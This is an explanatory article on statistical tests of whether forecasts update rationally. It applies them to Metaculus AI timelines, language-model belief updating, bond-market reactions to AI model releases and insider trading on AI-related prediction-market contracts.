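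A single path can justify rejecting rationality only if it is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecast starting at 50% has movement above about 2.07 less than 5% of the time under any process, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is near 1.31. The wilder path in the table is right at that suspected cutoff. In a more ordinary simulation, where the forecaster received many clues that were each right 75% of the time, only 0.2% of paths moved that much. There is no equivalent test for too little movement, since a rational forecast can rise from 50% to 100% in tiny steps when nothing happens.

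With many questions, the tester averages M − R over all the steps and divides the average by its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only when total movement is at least 3. Questions that start at 50% and run to settlement contribute an average of 0.25 movement each, so about 12 are enough. Questions about rare AI failures that start at 5% contribute an average of 0.0475 each, so the tester needs about 64.

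### What the movement test finds and misses

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 1.20 times the fall in uncertainty, so the volunteers' beliefs moved about 20% too much. The excess was partly a stable trait, since people whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second.

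Markets did better, with a ratio of 1.046 across 286,257 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair. Prices overreacted early in events and underreacted later, and the two errors nearly cancelled in the average. A baseball website's algorithm had a ratio of 0.931, so even a program that looks up how often teams won from similar positions can adjust its estimates too little.

The movement test can catch forecasters who pass a calibration test. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% on whether Google will top a leaderboard at the end of the year. Each week she gets a fresh clue that is right 75% of the time, forgets all the earlier ones, and says 75% or 25%. She is perfectly calibrated, because events she puts at 75% happen 75% of the time. But over ten weeks and settlement her movement averages about 1.09, more than four times the justified 0.25. Combining the clues would have made her forecasts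 much more accurate.

However, the movement test is poor at detecting a bias towards one answer. In one simulation, the forecaster started at 60% when the right starting point was 50%. With 100 series, the movement test rejected rationality 6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, while the test of the average revision rejected it 52% of the time. Forecasters who are consistently too cautious about AI progress have this kind of bias, so their average revision is worth testing separately.

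### Why noise looks like overreaction

The revision regression and the movement test both assume that the tester sees the forecaster's actual credence. Suppose the recorded number is instead the credence plus a random error with variance σ², independent across dates. Each step then includes two errors, one from each end, which add 2σ² to its expected squared change. The errors hardly affect the measured fall in uncertainty over the whole series, because it depends only on the first and last recorded numbers. Noise therefore makes a rational forecaster appear to overreact.

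In a market, the bid-ask spread can easily add more movement (the sum of squared price changes) than real changes in belief do. If the bid is 28 cents, the ask is 32, and trades happen at either price at random, the last price is always 2 cents too high or too low. That adds an average of 0.0008 of movement per trade, or 0.8 over 1,000 trades, whereas a rational forecast that starts at 30% should move by only 0.21 on average by settlement. Testers should use the midpoint of the bid and ask instead of the last trade, and record it once a day instead of after every trade.

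Small errors in people's stated credences explain little of the excess movement. In a simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, errors that kept 95% of the recorded numbers within 5 points of a 50% credence raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction from 1 to only 1.022. To explain the volunteers' 1.20, the errors would have to spread about 25 points on either side, which seems implausible. If someone's credence itself varies randomly by that much, the excess movement is a fault in her forecasts.

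In the revision regression, noise in the recorded credences makes b negative, because an error that raises one revision lowers the next. If a credence never changes, so that every recorded revision is noise, b is −0.5. The positive correlations Nordhaus found are therefore hard to explain as noise.

### Metaculus's dates for general AI

Metaculus's forecasts of when general AI will arrive are the best-known series of beliefs about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median forecast in February 2021 was 2036, with a 50% chance of arrival between 2029 and 2059. The question required a single system that could pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the math section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), do well on a set of language puzzles, and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. These criteria match those of the question that Metaculus now calls "weakly general AI".

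| Date of forecast | Median arrival | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | about 15 years |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |

The median date moved earlier by about nine years and then later by 16 months. The drift tests don't apply to these dates, because a rational forecaster's median date need not be a martingale. Suppose general AI will arrive in either 2028 or 2035, and next year's news is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of 2028. If that chance is now just over half, the median is 2028, and the news can only leave it there or move it to 2035.

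| | Now | After fast progress | After slow progress | Average next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 2028 | 45% | 65% | 25% | 45% |
| Median date | 2035 | 2028 | 2035 | 2031.5 |
| Mean date | 2031.85 | 2030.45 | 2033.25 | 2031.85 |

The forecaster can expect her median to move three and a half years earlier on average, even though she has made no mistake. Her median jumps whenever the probability she gives to 2028 crosses 50%, but it doesn't depend on how far above or below 50% that probability is.

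The mean date is a martingale, but it is a poor series to test. In 2021 the Metaculus distribution gave about a 10% chance that general AI would take more than a century, so the mean depended heavily on how far past a century those dates extended. If there is any chance that general AI never arrives, the mean is not finite. Augenblick and Rabin also show that the movement test works on expected dates only if the forecaster reports her uncertainty about the date. A ten-year shift is very large if she was sure to within two years, but unremarkable if her range covered a century.

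The test applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, which in the example is 45% now and 45% on average next year. Metaculus's published distributions show this probability at each point in time. In February 2021, Metaculus members gave arrival by 2029 about a 25% chance. By July 2026 their median was August 2028, so they gave arrival by 2029 a somewhat better than 50% chance.

Time passing without an arrival also moves the median later, even for a perfectly rational forecaster. When a period ends with no arrival, she removes the probability she had given to that period and scales up the rest. If the removed probability was F, the new median is the date by which her old distribution had reached (1 + F) / 2. In the 2021 distribution, F was about 25% for the years up to 2029. If 2029 came with no arrival and no other news, the new median would be the old 62.5% point. Assuming the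 probability between 2036 and 2059 was spread evenly, the median would have moved from 2036 to about 2047, a shift of about 11 years after eight years of waiting.

This effect can explain much of the recent delay. Suppose that in August 2025 members thought arrival was equally likely in any month, given that it had not happened yet, with an even chance of arrival within 20 months. Eleven months later, if they had learned only that it had not arrived, their median would still have been 20 months away, in March 2028. That would account for 11 of the 16 months of delay, leaving five to be explained by other news or changes in who was forecasting.

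The same assumption gives rough estimates of the fixed-date probability. The chance of arrival by August 2028 would have been 71% in August 2025. The passage of time without arrival would have lowered it to 58% by July 2026, and the actual figure was 50%. About 13 of the 21 points lost are therefore what someone who believed the original forecast should have expected, and do not indicate a loss of confidence in it.

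None of this is enough to show that Metaculus members were irrational. For a single forecast that starts at 25%, a tester can reject rationality only after movement of about 2.35, under the best general bound in Augenblick and Rabin for such starting points. That would take about 38 swings of 25 percentage points. Metaculus's other question on general AI has stricter criteria, but its forecasts respond to much of the same news, so it adds little evidence. A useful test would pool fixed-date probabilities from many AI questions on different subjects, with the questions chosen before anyone looked at how the forecasts had moved.

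Even a rejection could have causes other than poor updating by forecasters. New members with different views can move the median even if no one changes their mind, and a ruling on how strictly to read the four criteria would also move it. A tester with access to individual forecasts could avoid the effect of new members by following the same people over time.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have also tested the martingale property on language models, which can produce hundreds of series in an afternoon. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested models by having them continue a set of data in their prompt. For example, if a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, a model can predict the next patient's result directly, or first invent results for several other patients and then predict. Invented results add no information,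 so the prediction should be the same on average. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 roughly met this condition when they invented short sequences, but their predictions drifted on longer ones. These models are now several generations old, and the data were deliberately simple.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same ordinary multiple-choice question many times in a row and computed the exact probability of each option every time. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independent answers into the prompt beforehand removed most of the early drift. A stable average is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove one, because upward drift in some sequences of answers can cancel downward drift in others.

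Neither experiment involved a model reasoning its way to a forecast. For that, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models reason about questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model read each stage of the reasoning and assigned it a probability. The Martingale Score is the slope M in

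change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error.

The slope should be zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. He and colleagues call this entrenchment. When models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive slope. The average was 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on the forum opinions. With a slope of 0.037, a model that starts at 80% on one question and 20% on another will on average move those beliefs about 2 points further apart at each step of reasoning, with no new evidence about either.

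On forecasting questions, setups with larger Martingale Scores also had worse Brier scores. At a Martingale Score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%. There was no such link on the paper-review questions. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 Martingale Scores were negative and none was significantly different from zero, so debate may reduce entrenchment. One weakness is that the judge rated text, so a model that habitually writes cautiously at first and firmly at the end would get a positive score even if its credence never changed.

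Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite error. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of simulated laboratory experiments over about ten rounds, seeing each batch's results before choosing the next. A judge model estimated the probability each model gave to a given ingredient being in the best recipe. At every round, these probabilities moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and high probabilities tended to fall back. The first results moved them about three times as much as later ones, which suggests that the models largely abandoned what they knew beforehand.

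Akke and colleagues also corrected both measures for noise. To test the correction, they simulated 300 runs by a perfectly rational agent and added random errors to its beliefs.

| Measure (0 is rational) | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of belief changes | −0.035 | +0.002 |
| Excess movement per step | +0.024 | −0.001 |

Without the correction, the rational agent would appear to overreact. For the slope, they used the previous belief instead of the current one, because the previous belief's error does not also appear in the latest change. For movement, they estimated the noise from the tendency of consecutive changes to reverse each other and subtracted it. The subtraction probably makes their finding conservative, since a model that actually overreacts and then corrects itself also produces reversals.

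By the same algebra, noise pushes the slope down, so it can't explain the positive entrenchment scores that He and colleagues found, and their true slopes may have been larger. Noise could explain some of the negative scores in debates.

The two findings are compatible because one set of models reasoned without new evidence and the other received data. The studies also used different models, which could partly explain the contrast. Someone who uses an AI system to forecast events should test it both with a fixed set of documents and with news arriving each day.

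Such a tester can measure the noise by asking for each forecast twice in separate sessions. Half the average squared difference between the two answers estimates σ². If the answers typically differ by 8 points, σ² is 0.0032 and noise adds 0.0064 of movement a day, or 0.19 over 30 days. That is about three quarters of the 0.25 expected from a rational forecast that starts at 50% and runs to settlement.

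## Measuring how markets react to new AI models

An event study measures how prices move around dated news, such as the release of a new AI model, and compares those movements with movements at other times. Drift tests, by contrast, look for patterns across a whole series of forecasts. Economists have mostly run event studies on shares and bonds, but the method also works on prediction-market contracts.

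### The steps

1. Choose the release dates by a rule, before looking at any prices. Someone who lists the releases she remembers will mostly list the ones that moved markets.
2. Choose a window around each date. A short window misses leaks and slow reactions, and a long one lets in unrelated news.
3. Measure the change in price from the start of the window to the end, and average it over the releases. Studies of shares first subtract the return that the market's overall movement would predict.
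4. Repeat the calculation on dates without a release, to see how often chance produces an average change as large.

Suppose a bond's yield typically changes by 0.06 percentage points a day. Over 30 trading days, unrelated news will typically move it by about 0.33 points, which would hide a 0.1-point reaction to one model release. Averaging over 30 separate releases cuts the noise to about 0.06 points, so a 0.1-point reaction starts to be visible.

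If the price is efficient with respect to public information, it should respond promptly to a release and then move in no predictable direction. Before the release, the expected price change should also be zero, apart from interest and any risk premium, because traders have already priced in the average release. The price can therefore jump a long way after one release, but it shouldn't keep jumping the same way after most of them.

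### Fast and slow reactions

The choice of time window matters a great deal when markets react slowly. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared market reactions to two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, when Nvidia's shares lost 17.0%. Markets reacted almost immediately to Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026. Nvidia lost only 4.6% between 15 and 17 July, while Zhipu AI, a rival Chinese lab, lost 35.1%.

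A study with a two-day window would have missed the R1 reaction almost entirely. The delay could mean either that investors were slow to react to the model, prices and benchmark scores DeepSeek had already published, or that they reacted promptly to outside analyses and adoption data that appeared during those days. Taboga chose his windows using market commentary about when prices moved, which suits a description of two episodes but guarantees a large reaction. Both windows also overlap with company earnings reports, and he does not claim to have isolated the effect of either model.

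*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses fixed windows and many more releases. It compares the shares most exposed to AI with the least exposed ones, after adjusting for the overall market. Across 29 releases by leading companies, the most exposed shares outperformed the least exposed by 0.68% from the release day through the next day, and by 1.23% through the fifth day after. The second figure could reflect a slow reaction, but showing that would require examining the later days separately. The consistent gain is also odd for an efficient market, unless it compensates investors for risk.

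### Bond yields around 30 releases

The most thorough event study of AI releases, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026), examines ordinary US Treasury bonds and TIPS, which are Treasury bonds that protect the holder against inflation. A bond's yield is the annual return that a buyer locks in, so it falls when the bond's price rises.

The study covered 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, all for major updates to the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These four labs appeared most consistently near the top of the Arena leaderboard. The study used windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each date.

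These windows overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 days cover 1,830 days in total, but the period has only about 800 trading days. For example, 1 April 2025 was five trading days after the release of Gemini 2.5 and nine before that of GPT-4.1. Andrews and Farboodi therefore fitted a regression to daily yield changes,

Δy_t = Σ_τ Σ_j α_j × 1[t = τ + j] + error,

where τ is a release date and j the number of trading days from it. The change on 1 April is then α₅ + α₋₉ plus the error, if we use the shorter window. Adding up the α's from the start of the window gives the average path of yields around a release. This assumes that the reactions to different releases are alike and simply add together.

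Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower 30 trading days after the release. Andrews and Farboodi tested this against chance in two ways:

- **Permutation.** They drew 5,000 sets of random trading dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and ran the regression on each set. This test is valid if release dates are as good as random within a year.
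- **Time shift.** They kept the release dates and slid the yield series forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows labs to react to each other's releases, but it assumes that yield changes behave alike throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, which leaves only 22 of the 30.

They then split the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI, on the stricter of its two questions, moved earlier or later around each release. The table shows p-values corrected for testing many maturities. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields.

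| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where the date moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where it moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all 30 releases together is modest. The permutation test gives a p-value of 0.078, after doubling the smaller of the two windows' p-values to correct for choosing between them. The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases that brought the date closer, with a p-value of 0.014 after the same correction.

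A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. So Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved. Over the 15-day window, the rank correlation for ten-year Treasuries was 0.50, so yields tended to fall more when the date moved earlier. Over 30 days it was 0.15, which could easily be chance.

Dropping any one release date left a similar fall in yields. This included GPT-4's date, 14 March 2023, which was a concern because Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier. Dropping certain sets of two or three dates removed the statistical significance, though yields still fell. The fall at longer maturities remained significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of news.

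My main reservation is that the rule for choosing releases changed between versions of the paper. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* describes an earlier version with 15 releases by five labs, including DeepSeek. The 30-release version leaves DeepSeek out of the main sample. The pattern persists, with less statistical significance, when Andrews and Farboodi add DeepSeek and Meta. Seven of the 30 releases came out after the first version appeared in July 2025. Testing those seven separately, along with the releases of 2026, would be a cleaner check.

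### Why yields should carry beliefs about AI

The pricing formula for contracts also applies to a bond that is guaranteed to pay one dollar in 20 years, so the bond's price today is what that future dollar is worth to investors now. Investors who expect to be much richer by then, or who fear extinction, value that dollar less, so they pay less for the bond and its yield is higher. On this basis, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting either outcome should raise real interest rates.

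In the simplified model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the long-term real yield is roughly

impatience + γ × expected growth + annual chance of an extreme outcome − a term for uncertainty about growth.

Here γ, set at 2, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. An extreme outcome is one after which money no longer matters, because either people are extinct or everything is abundant.

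Uncertainty should affect yields more at longer horizons, but they found little sign of that. The remaining effect was a general fall of 0.098 percentage points per release in the yields that investors could lock in today for years beyond the next ten. If the fall came entirely from growth, expected annual consumption growth fell by 0.098 / 2 = 0.049 points. If it came entirely from extreme outcomes, their annual probability fell by 0.098 points.

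Over 30 releases, these revisions add up to 1.47 points of annual growth or 2.93 points of annual probability. The second figure is hard to believe. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 2.93% a year, or about 26% over a decade, before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. (News between releases could have pushed the probability back up, which would weaken this objection.)

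Another check suggests that extreme outcomes are not the whole explanation. Treasuries and TIPS would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio moved around model releases for bonds with maturities of nine years or more, though the change was only marginally significant.

### Rival readings

The natural interpretation of the fall is that better AI models make investors more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extinction, but several economists have proposed other explanations.

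Bond prices depend on the people who buy bonds, who may fare differently from the economy as a whole. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which AI that automates most labour raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism as a shift of wealth towards people who hold risky assets, while the people who price safe bonds expect to consume less. In a related account, AI enriches wealthy households, which save more and bid up the price of safe bonds.

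*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached the opposite result a year earlier. In its model, households expect their share of future AI labour to depend on their wealth, so they compete to accumulate wealth and interest rates rise substantially before the technology arrives. If the direction in which yields move depends on such assumptions, investors' beliefs about AI can't be identified from yields alone.

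*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, argues that faster growth makes US government debt safer, and should lower its yield, because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points (1.01 elsewhere in the piece). In the earlier sample of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over 15 days. By these estimates, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.01 points per release to explain that fall.

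This explanation has the advantage of requiring much smaller changes in belief. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the cost of insuring against a US default over five years mostly moved as it did at other times, even though five-year yields fell. That insurance should have become cheaper if investors had come to see the debt as safer.

**Open and closed models.** Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, 30-year yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points for open ones. The change was close to zero when both kinds were pooled, so the large cumulative fall in the original study could come from leaving out most open models.

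Björkegren found no meaningful difference when he split releases by which way the Metaculus date moved, which conflicts with the result of Andrews and Farboodi's main split. He also split the releases by Arena score, by distance from the best model, by country, and by whether the model was open or closed. With five splits, there is about a 23% chance that at least one passes a 5% test by luck, if the tests are independent. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap between open and closed models, which had p-values below 0.01, but the rise around open models alone was weaker and sometimes hard to distinguish from the trend.

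None of these readings obviously explains why yields fell when the Metaculus date moved earlier but did not rise when it moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were good news about AI. Metaculus's probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 encouraging releases and 0.5 points around the 13 disappointing ones. Since late 2023 that probability has stayed above 95% and hardly moved, so this evidence comes from a few early releases.

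### What the level of yields can't tell us

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish originally looked at the level of interest rates instead of changes around model releases. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argued that low real rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly underestimating it. If markets were underestimating it, anyone confident of short timelines could profit by betting that rates would rise.

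Long-term yields have since risen a lot, but that doesn't show that investors now expect explosive growth, and someone who bet on rising rates in 2023 because of AI may have made money for a different reason. In May, the 30-year yield reached its highest level since 2007, which analysts blamed on inflation fears, expectations about the Federal Reserve and borrowing by technology companies, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated that AI investment could add long-term debt equivalent to about an eighth of what the Treasury issues this year. In *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), MSCI doubts that this borrowing explains much of the rise.

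The Federal Reserve also affects yields by buying bonds. In *America's Risky Debt*, Lustig (2026) argues that the Fed should stop intervening except in narrow circumstances, so that bond prices are accurate signals again. If he is right, part of any yield reflects Fed policy rather than investors' beliefs.

### Movement before the release

In Andrews and Farboodi's regressions, yields follow their usual path until 10 to 15 trading days before a release and then start to fall. There are at least four possible causes:

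- Some people knew about the model. METR had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in advance. Testing for trades on such leaks requires different methods.
- Investors learned from public hints, such as rumours or a company's remarks about its plans.
- Labs may time their releases to suit market conditions or other events, so that whatever moves yields also moves release dates. Andrews and Farboodi compared the releases with dates drawn from central bank meetings, technology conferences and economic announcements, and the fall around encouraging releases stayed significant at long maturities.
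- The early fall could be chance, or a reaction to another lab's release that the regression failed to separate.

Prices can move before a model is announced even in an efficient market, because they respond when information reaches traders. But early movement makes the speed of response impossible to measure, because nobody knows when traders first got the information.

The later movement in yields doesn't settle the question either. Yields stayed lower for weeks, as efficiency predicts if the initial reaction was correct. But judging whether the reaction had the right size and direction requires a model of the correct reaction, and the models above disagree even about whether yields should rise or fall.

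The repeated falls in yields are harder to reconcile with market efficiency. A 0.1-point fall in yield raises the price of a ten-year bond with no interest payments by about 1%. If this happened predictably, a trader could buy before each release and sell afterwards at a profit. She would have needed to know the dates weeks ahead, though, and in 2025 there were so many releases that she would have held bonds for most of the year. She also couldn't have bought only around the encouraging releases, because Andrews and Farboodi identify those from Metaculus forecasts up to 15 trading days after the release. With only thirty releases, investors may have been surprised in the same direction more often than not by chance.

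### The same study on a contract

A contract on AI avoids much of this trouble because its rules specify which outcome pays and a better model from one lab clearly raises that lab's chance of topping a leaderboard. Prices are also available hourly.

The tester uses a rule to list every flagship release, records the minute of each announcement, and picks one contract per release, such as the contract on whether the releasing lab will hold first place at the end of the month. She records the midpoint of the bid and ask every hour from a day before the release to two days after. She then converts each midpoint to log-odds and measures the change since just before the release. The table shows an invented example.

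| Time | Price | Log-odds | Change since release | Share of final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before release | 40 cents | −0.41 | | |
| 1 hour after | 52 cents | 0.08 | 0.49 | 60% |
| 3 hours after | 58 cents | 0.32 | 0.73 | 90% |
| 6 hours after | 60 cents | 0.41 | 0.81 | 100% |
| 24 hours after | 60 cents | 0.41 | 0.81 | 100% |

Log-odds make reactions comparable across contracts with different prices. News that multiplies the odds by 1.5 moves a contract from 50 cents to 60, but moves one at 90 cents only to 93. In log-odds, both changes are 0.41.

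Log-odds are the wrong scale for testing drift, however, because a rational forecaster's log-odds aren't a martingale. If a contract at 80 cents is equally likely to go to 70 or 90, its expected price is still 80, but its average log-odds rise from 1.39 to 1.52. The drift test should therefore use prices:

p₂₄ − p₁ = a + b × (p₁ − p₀) + error,

where the subscripts are hours after the release. As in the regression of revisions on earlier revisions, a and b should be zero. The path in the table has 12 cents of movement in the first hour and 8 more afterwards, and if that were typical, b would be about 0.67. If first-hour changes vary by about 8 cents and later, unrelated changes by about 5, then 30 releases give b a standard error of 5 / (8 × √30) = 0.11, so the test could detect a slow reaction of that size easily. The tester should also run it on the same hours of weeks without a release.

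The price of a contract that settles on Arena results may move once when a company announces its model and again when Arena publishes the model's score. These events should be timed separately, because pooling them would make two prompt reactions look like one slow one.

Nobody seems to have published an hour-by-hour study of this kind for AI contracts. Björkegren mentions one case, a Polymarket question on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5. The price began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the release. That contract was about the release date, so the rise doesn't show how quickly traders judge a model's quality.

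*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026), the nearest full study, compares Kalshi prices during live professional basketball games with a win probability calculated from public play-by-play data. When that probability changed by 10 points within a minute, the contract's price moved by about 6.4 cents in the same minute, and the shortfall predicted further movement over the next several minutes. If a price starts at 50 cents and should be 60, a trader who buys at 56.4 expects to gain 3.6 cents before costs. A fee rate of 0.07 reduces that gain by 1.7 cents, and the bid-ask spread reduces it further.

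Traders may well react more slowly to new AI models than to baskets in a basketball game. A basket changes the score at once, and its effect on a team's chances is easy to calculate, whereas people need hours or days to find out how good a new model is. If prices move slowly after a release, traders could therefore still be reacting promptly to information as it arrives. The best time to test their speed is probably when a leaderboard named in a contract's rules publishes a new score.

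## Testing for private information in prices

When a contract's price moves ahead of an announcement, traders may have guessed well, or some of them may have known the news in advance. Under the strong form of market efficiency, prices reflect private information. If staff at an AI company know on Monday that a model will come out on Thursday, a contract that pays $1 if the model is released by Friday should cost close to $1 on Monday.

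Prices on secret events can fall far short of strong-form efficiency. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether the US would strike Iran by 28 February 2026. Seventy-one minutes before news of the strike broke, the price implied a 17% chance. The people carrying out the operation presumably put the chance much higher. Six newly created accounts that had bought Yes at prices as low as 10 cents earned about $1.2 million in total, which is itself evidence against strong-form efficiency.

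### Movement before the news

A tester can start by measuring how much of the price's total movement came before the announcement. If p₀ is the price on a fixed earlier date, p₁ the last price before the announcement and o the outcome, the early share is

L = (p₁ − p₀) / (o − p₀).

Under the strong form, L is 1 if insiders were certain of the outcome. But a positive L doesn't show a leak, because public news also moves prices. Suppose no insiders trade in a contract that costs 40 cents, and public news will move its price to 70 cents with probability 1/3 or to 25 cents with probability 2/3. After the news, the average price is 51 cents among such contracts that pay and 32.5 cents among those that don't. L is about 0.19 in both groups.

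The test therefore needs a comparison group. Staff know release dates in advance, but nobody knows how voters will rank a model on Arena, so a larger early share in release-date contracts than in Arena contracts would be consistent with leaks. It would not prove them, because journalists also publish more rumours about releases. Either leaks or rumours could explain why the GPT-5 contract began to rise four days before the release.

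Release-date contracts are a sensible place to look for private information. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a given date.

### Testing accounts

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so a tester can also examine individual accounts. Signs of private information include a burst of volume with no public news, large bets from new accounts, and high returns on bets placed shortly before an announcement.

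A sign-randomisation test checks whether luck could explain an account's returns. Suppose an account bought ten contracts on unrelated events at 50 cents each, and nine of them paid. The tester keeps the dates, prices and sizes of the bets, flips a coin to decide whether each was on Yes or No, and recalculates the profit. Over thousands of repetitions, the random bets do at least as well as the account 1.1% of the time.

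In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Gómez-Cram and colleagues ran this kind of test on Polymarket's complete trading history. They concluded that about 54,000 of the 1.72 million accounts (3.14%) were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. They also identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information.

With so many accounts, luck produces many impressive records. If all 1.72 million had each placed ten coin-toss bets, about 18,500 would have won at least nine. A tester can set a much stricter threshold, or check whether the accounts she flags keep winning on later bets. Neither method helps much with an account that places one large bet and disappears, which is what a cautious insider would do. A long winning record also doesn't show where the trader's information came from, since a careful reader of public documents can have one too.

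### Choosing accounts after they have won

The main mistake is to look for suspicious accounts among the winners. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events, such as the releases of Sora and GPT-5. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, gives the company's most striking example, in which 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser.

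To judge this, we also need to know how many new accounts bet on the wrong outcome. If 13 others did, an analyst who counted only winners would have found 13 suspicious accounts whichever outcome occurred. If none did and the price was 50 cents, the chance that 13 independent bettors would all be right by luck is one in 8,192. But one person can open 13 accounts, and the 13 bets would then count as only one guess.

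Mitts and Ofir flagged more than 210,000 suspicious bets on Polymarket between February 2024 and February 2026, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, with a win rate of nearly 70% and a total profit of $143 million, or about $680 a bet. If profit was one of the criteria for flagging a bet, though, some of the high win rate comes from the selection.

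A tester can avoid the trap by fixing the rule first:

1. Define a suspicious bet using only what was visible when the trader placed it, such as the account's age, the size of the bet and the hours left until the deadline.
2. Apply the rule to every release contract, including those where no release came.
3. Average the profit per contract over the flagged bets, counting each release once.
4. Apply the same rule to contracts on which nobody could have had inside information.

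The number of releases limits what this test can detect. At a price of 30 cents, an uninformed bettor's profit has a standard deviation of 46 cents, so an average over 30 releases has a standard error of about 8 cents. If insiders placed a quarter of the flagged bets and always won, while everyone else broke even on average, the average profit would be 17.5 cents, or about two standard errors. If insiders placed a smaller share of the bets, the test would probably miss them.

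Another test is to look for suspicious trading across connected companies. In *Trading on Violence*, Sethi points to evidence of insider trading before the earnings reports of companies that share an auditor. Someone testing AI prediction markets could similarly check whether suspicious bets cluster before the releases of models that went through the same outside evaluator or cloud provider. Luck alone would be unlikely to produce such a pattern.

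All of these methods work best after the event. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which proposes a score for leakage, describes a substantial gap between identifying informed trades afterwards and detecting them as they happen.

### Cases involving AI companies

The table gives the position in early December 2026. It includes a soldier's case because its rulings affect the others.

| Bets | Money | Status |
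|---|---|---|
| Google search rankings (account "AlphaRaccoon") | About $2.75 million risked, $1.2 million alleged profit | Michele Spagnuolo charged in May 2026; he has asked the court to dismiss the case |
| Launch day of Gemini 3.0 (same account) | Over $150,000 reported profit | Not among the bets described in reports of the charges |
| Undisclosed bets by an OpenAI employee | Undisclosed | Employee dismissed |
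| Release of GPT-5.2 by 13 December 2025 (four accounts) | Over $13,000 profit | Suspicion only |
| Capture of Nicolás Maduro | Over $400,000 alleged profit | Gannon Ken Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty; trial due to start on 7 December |

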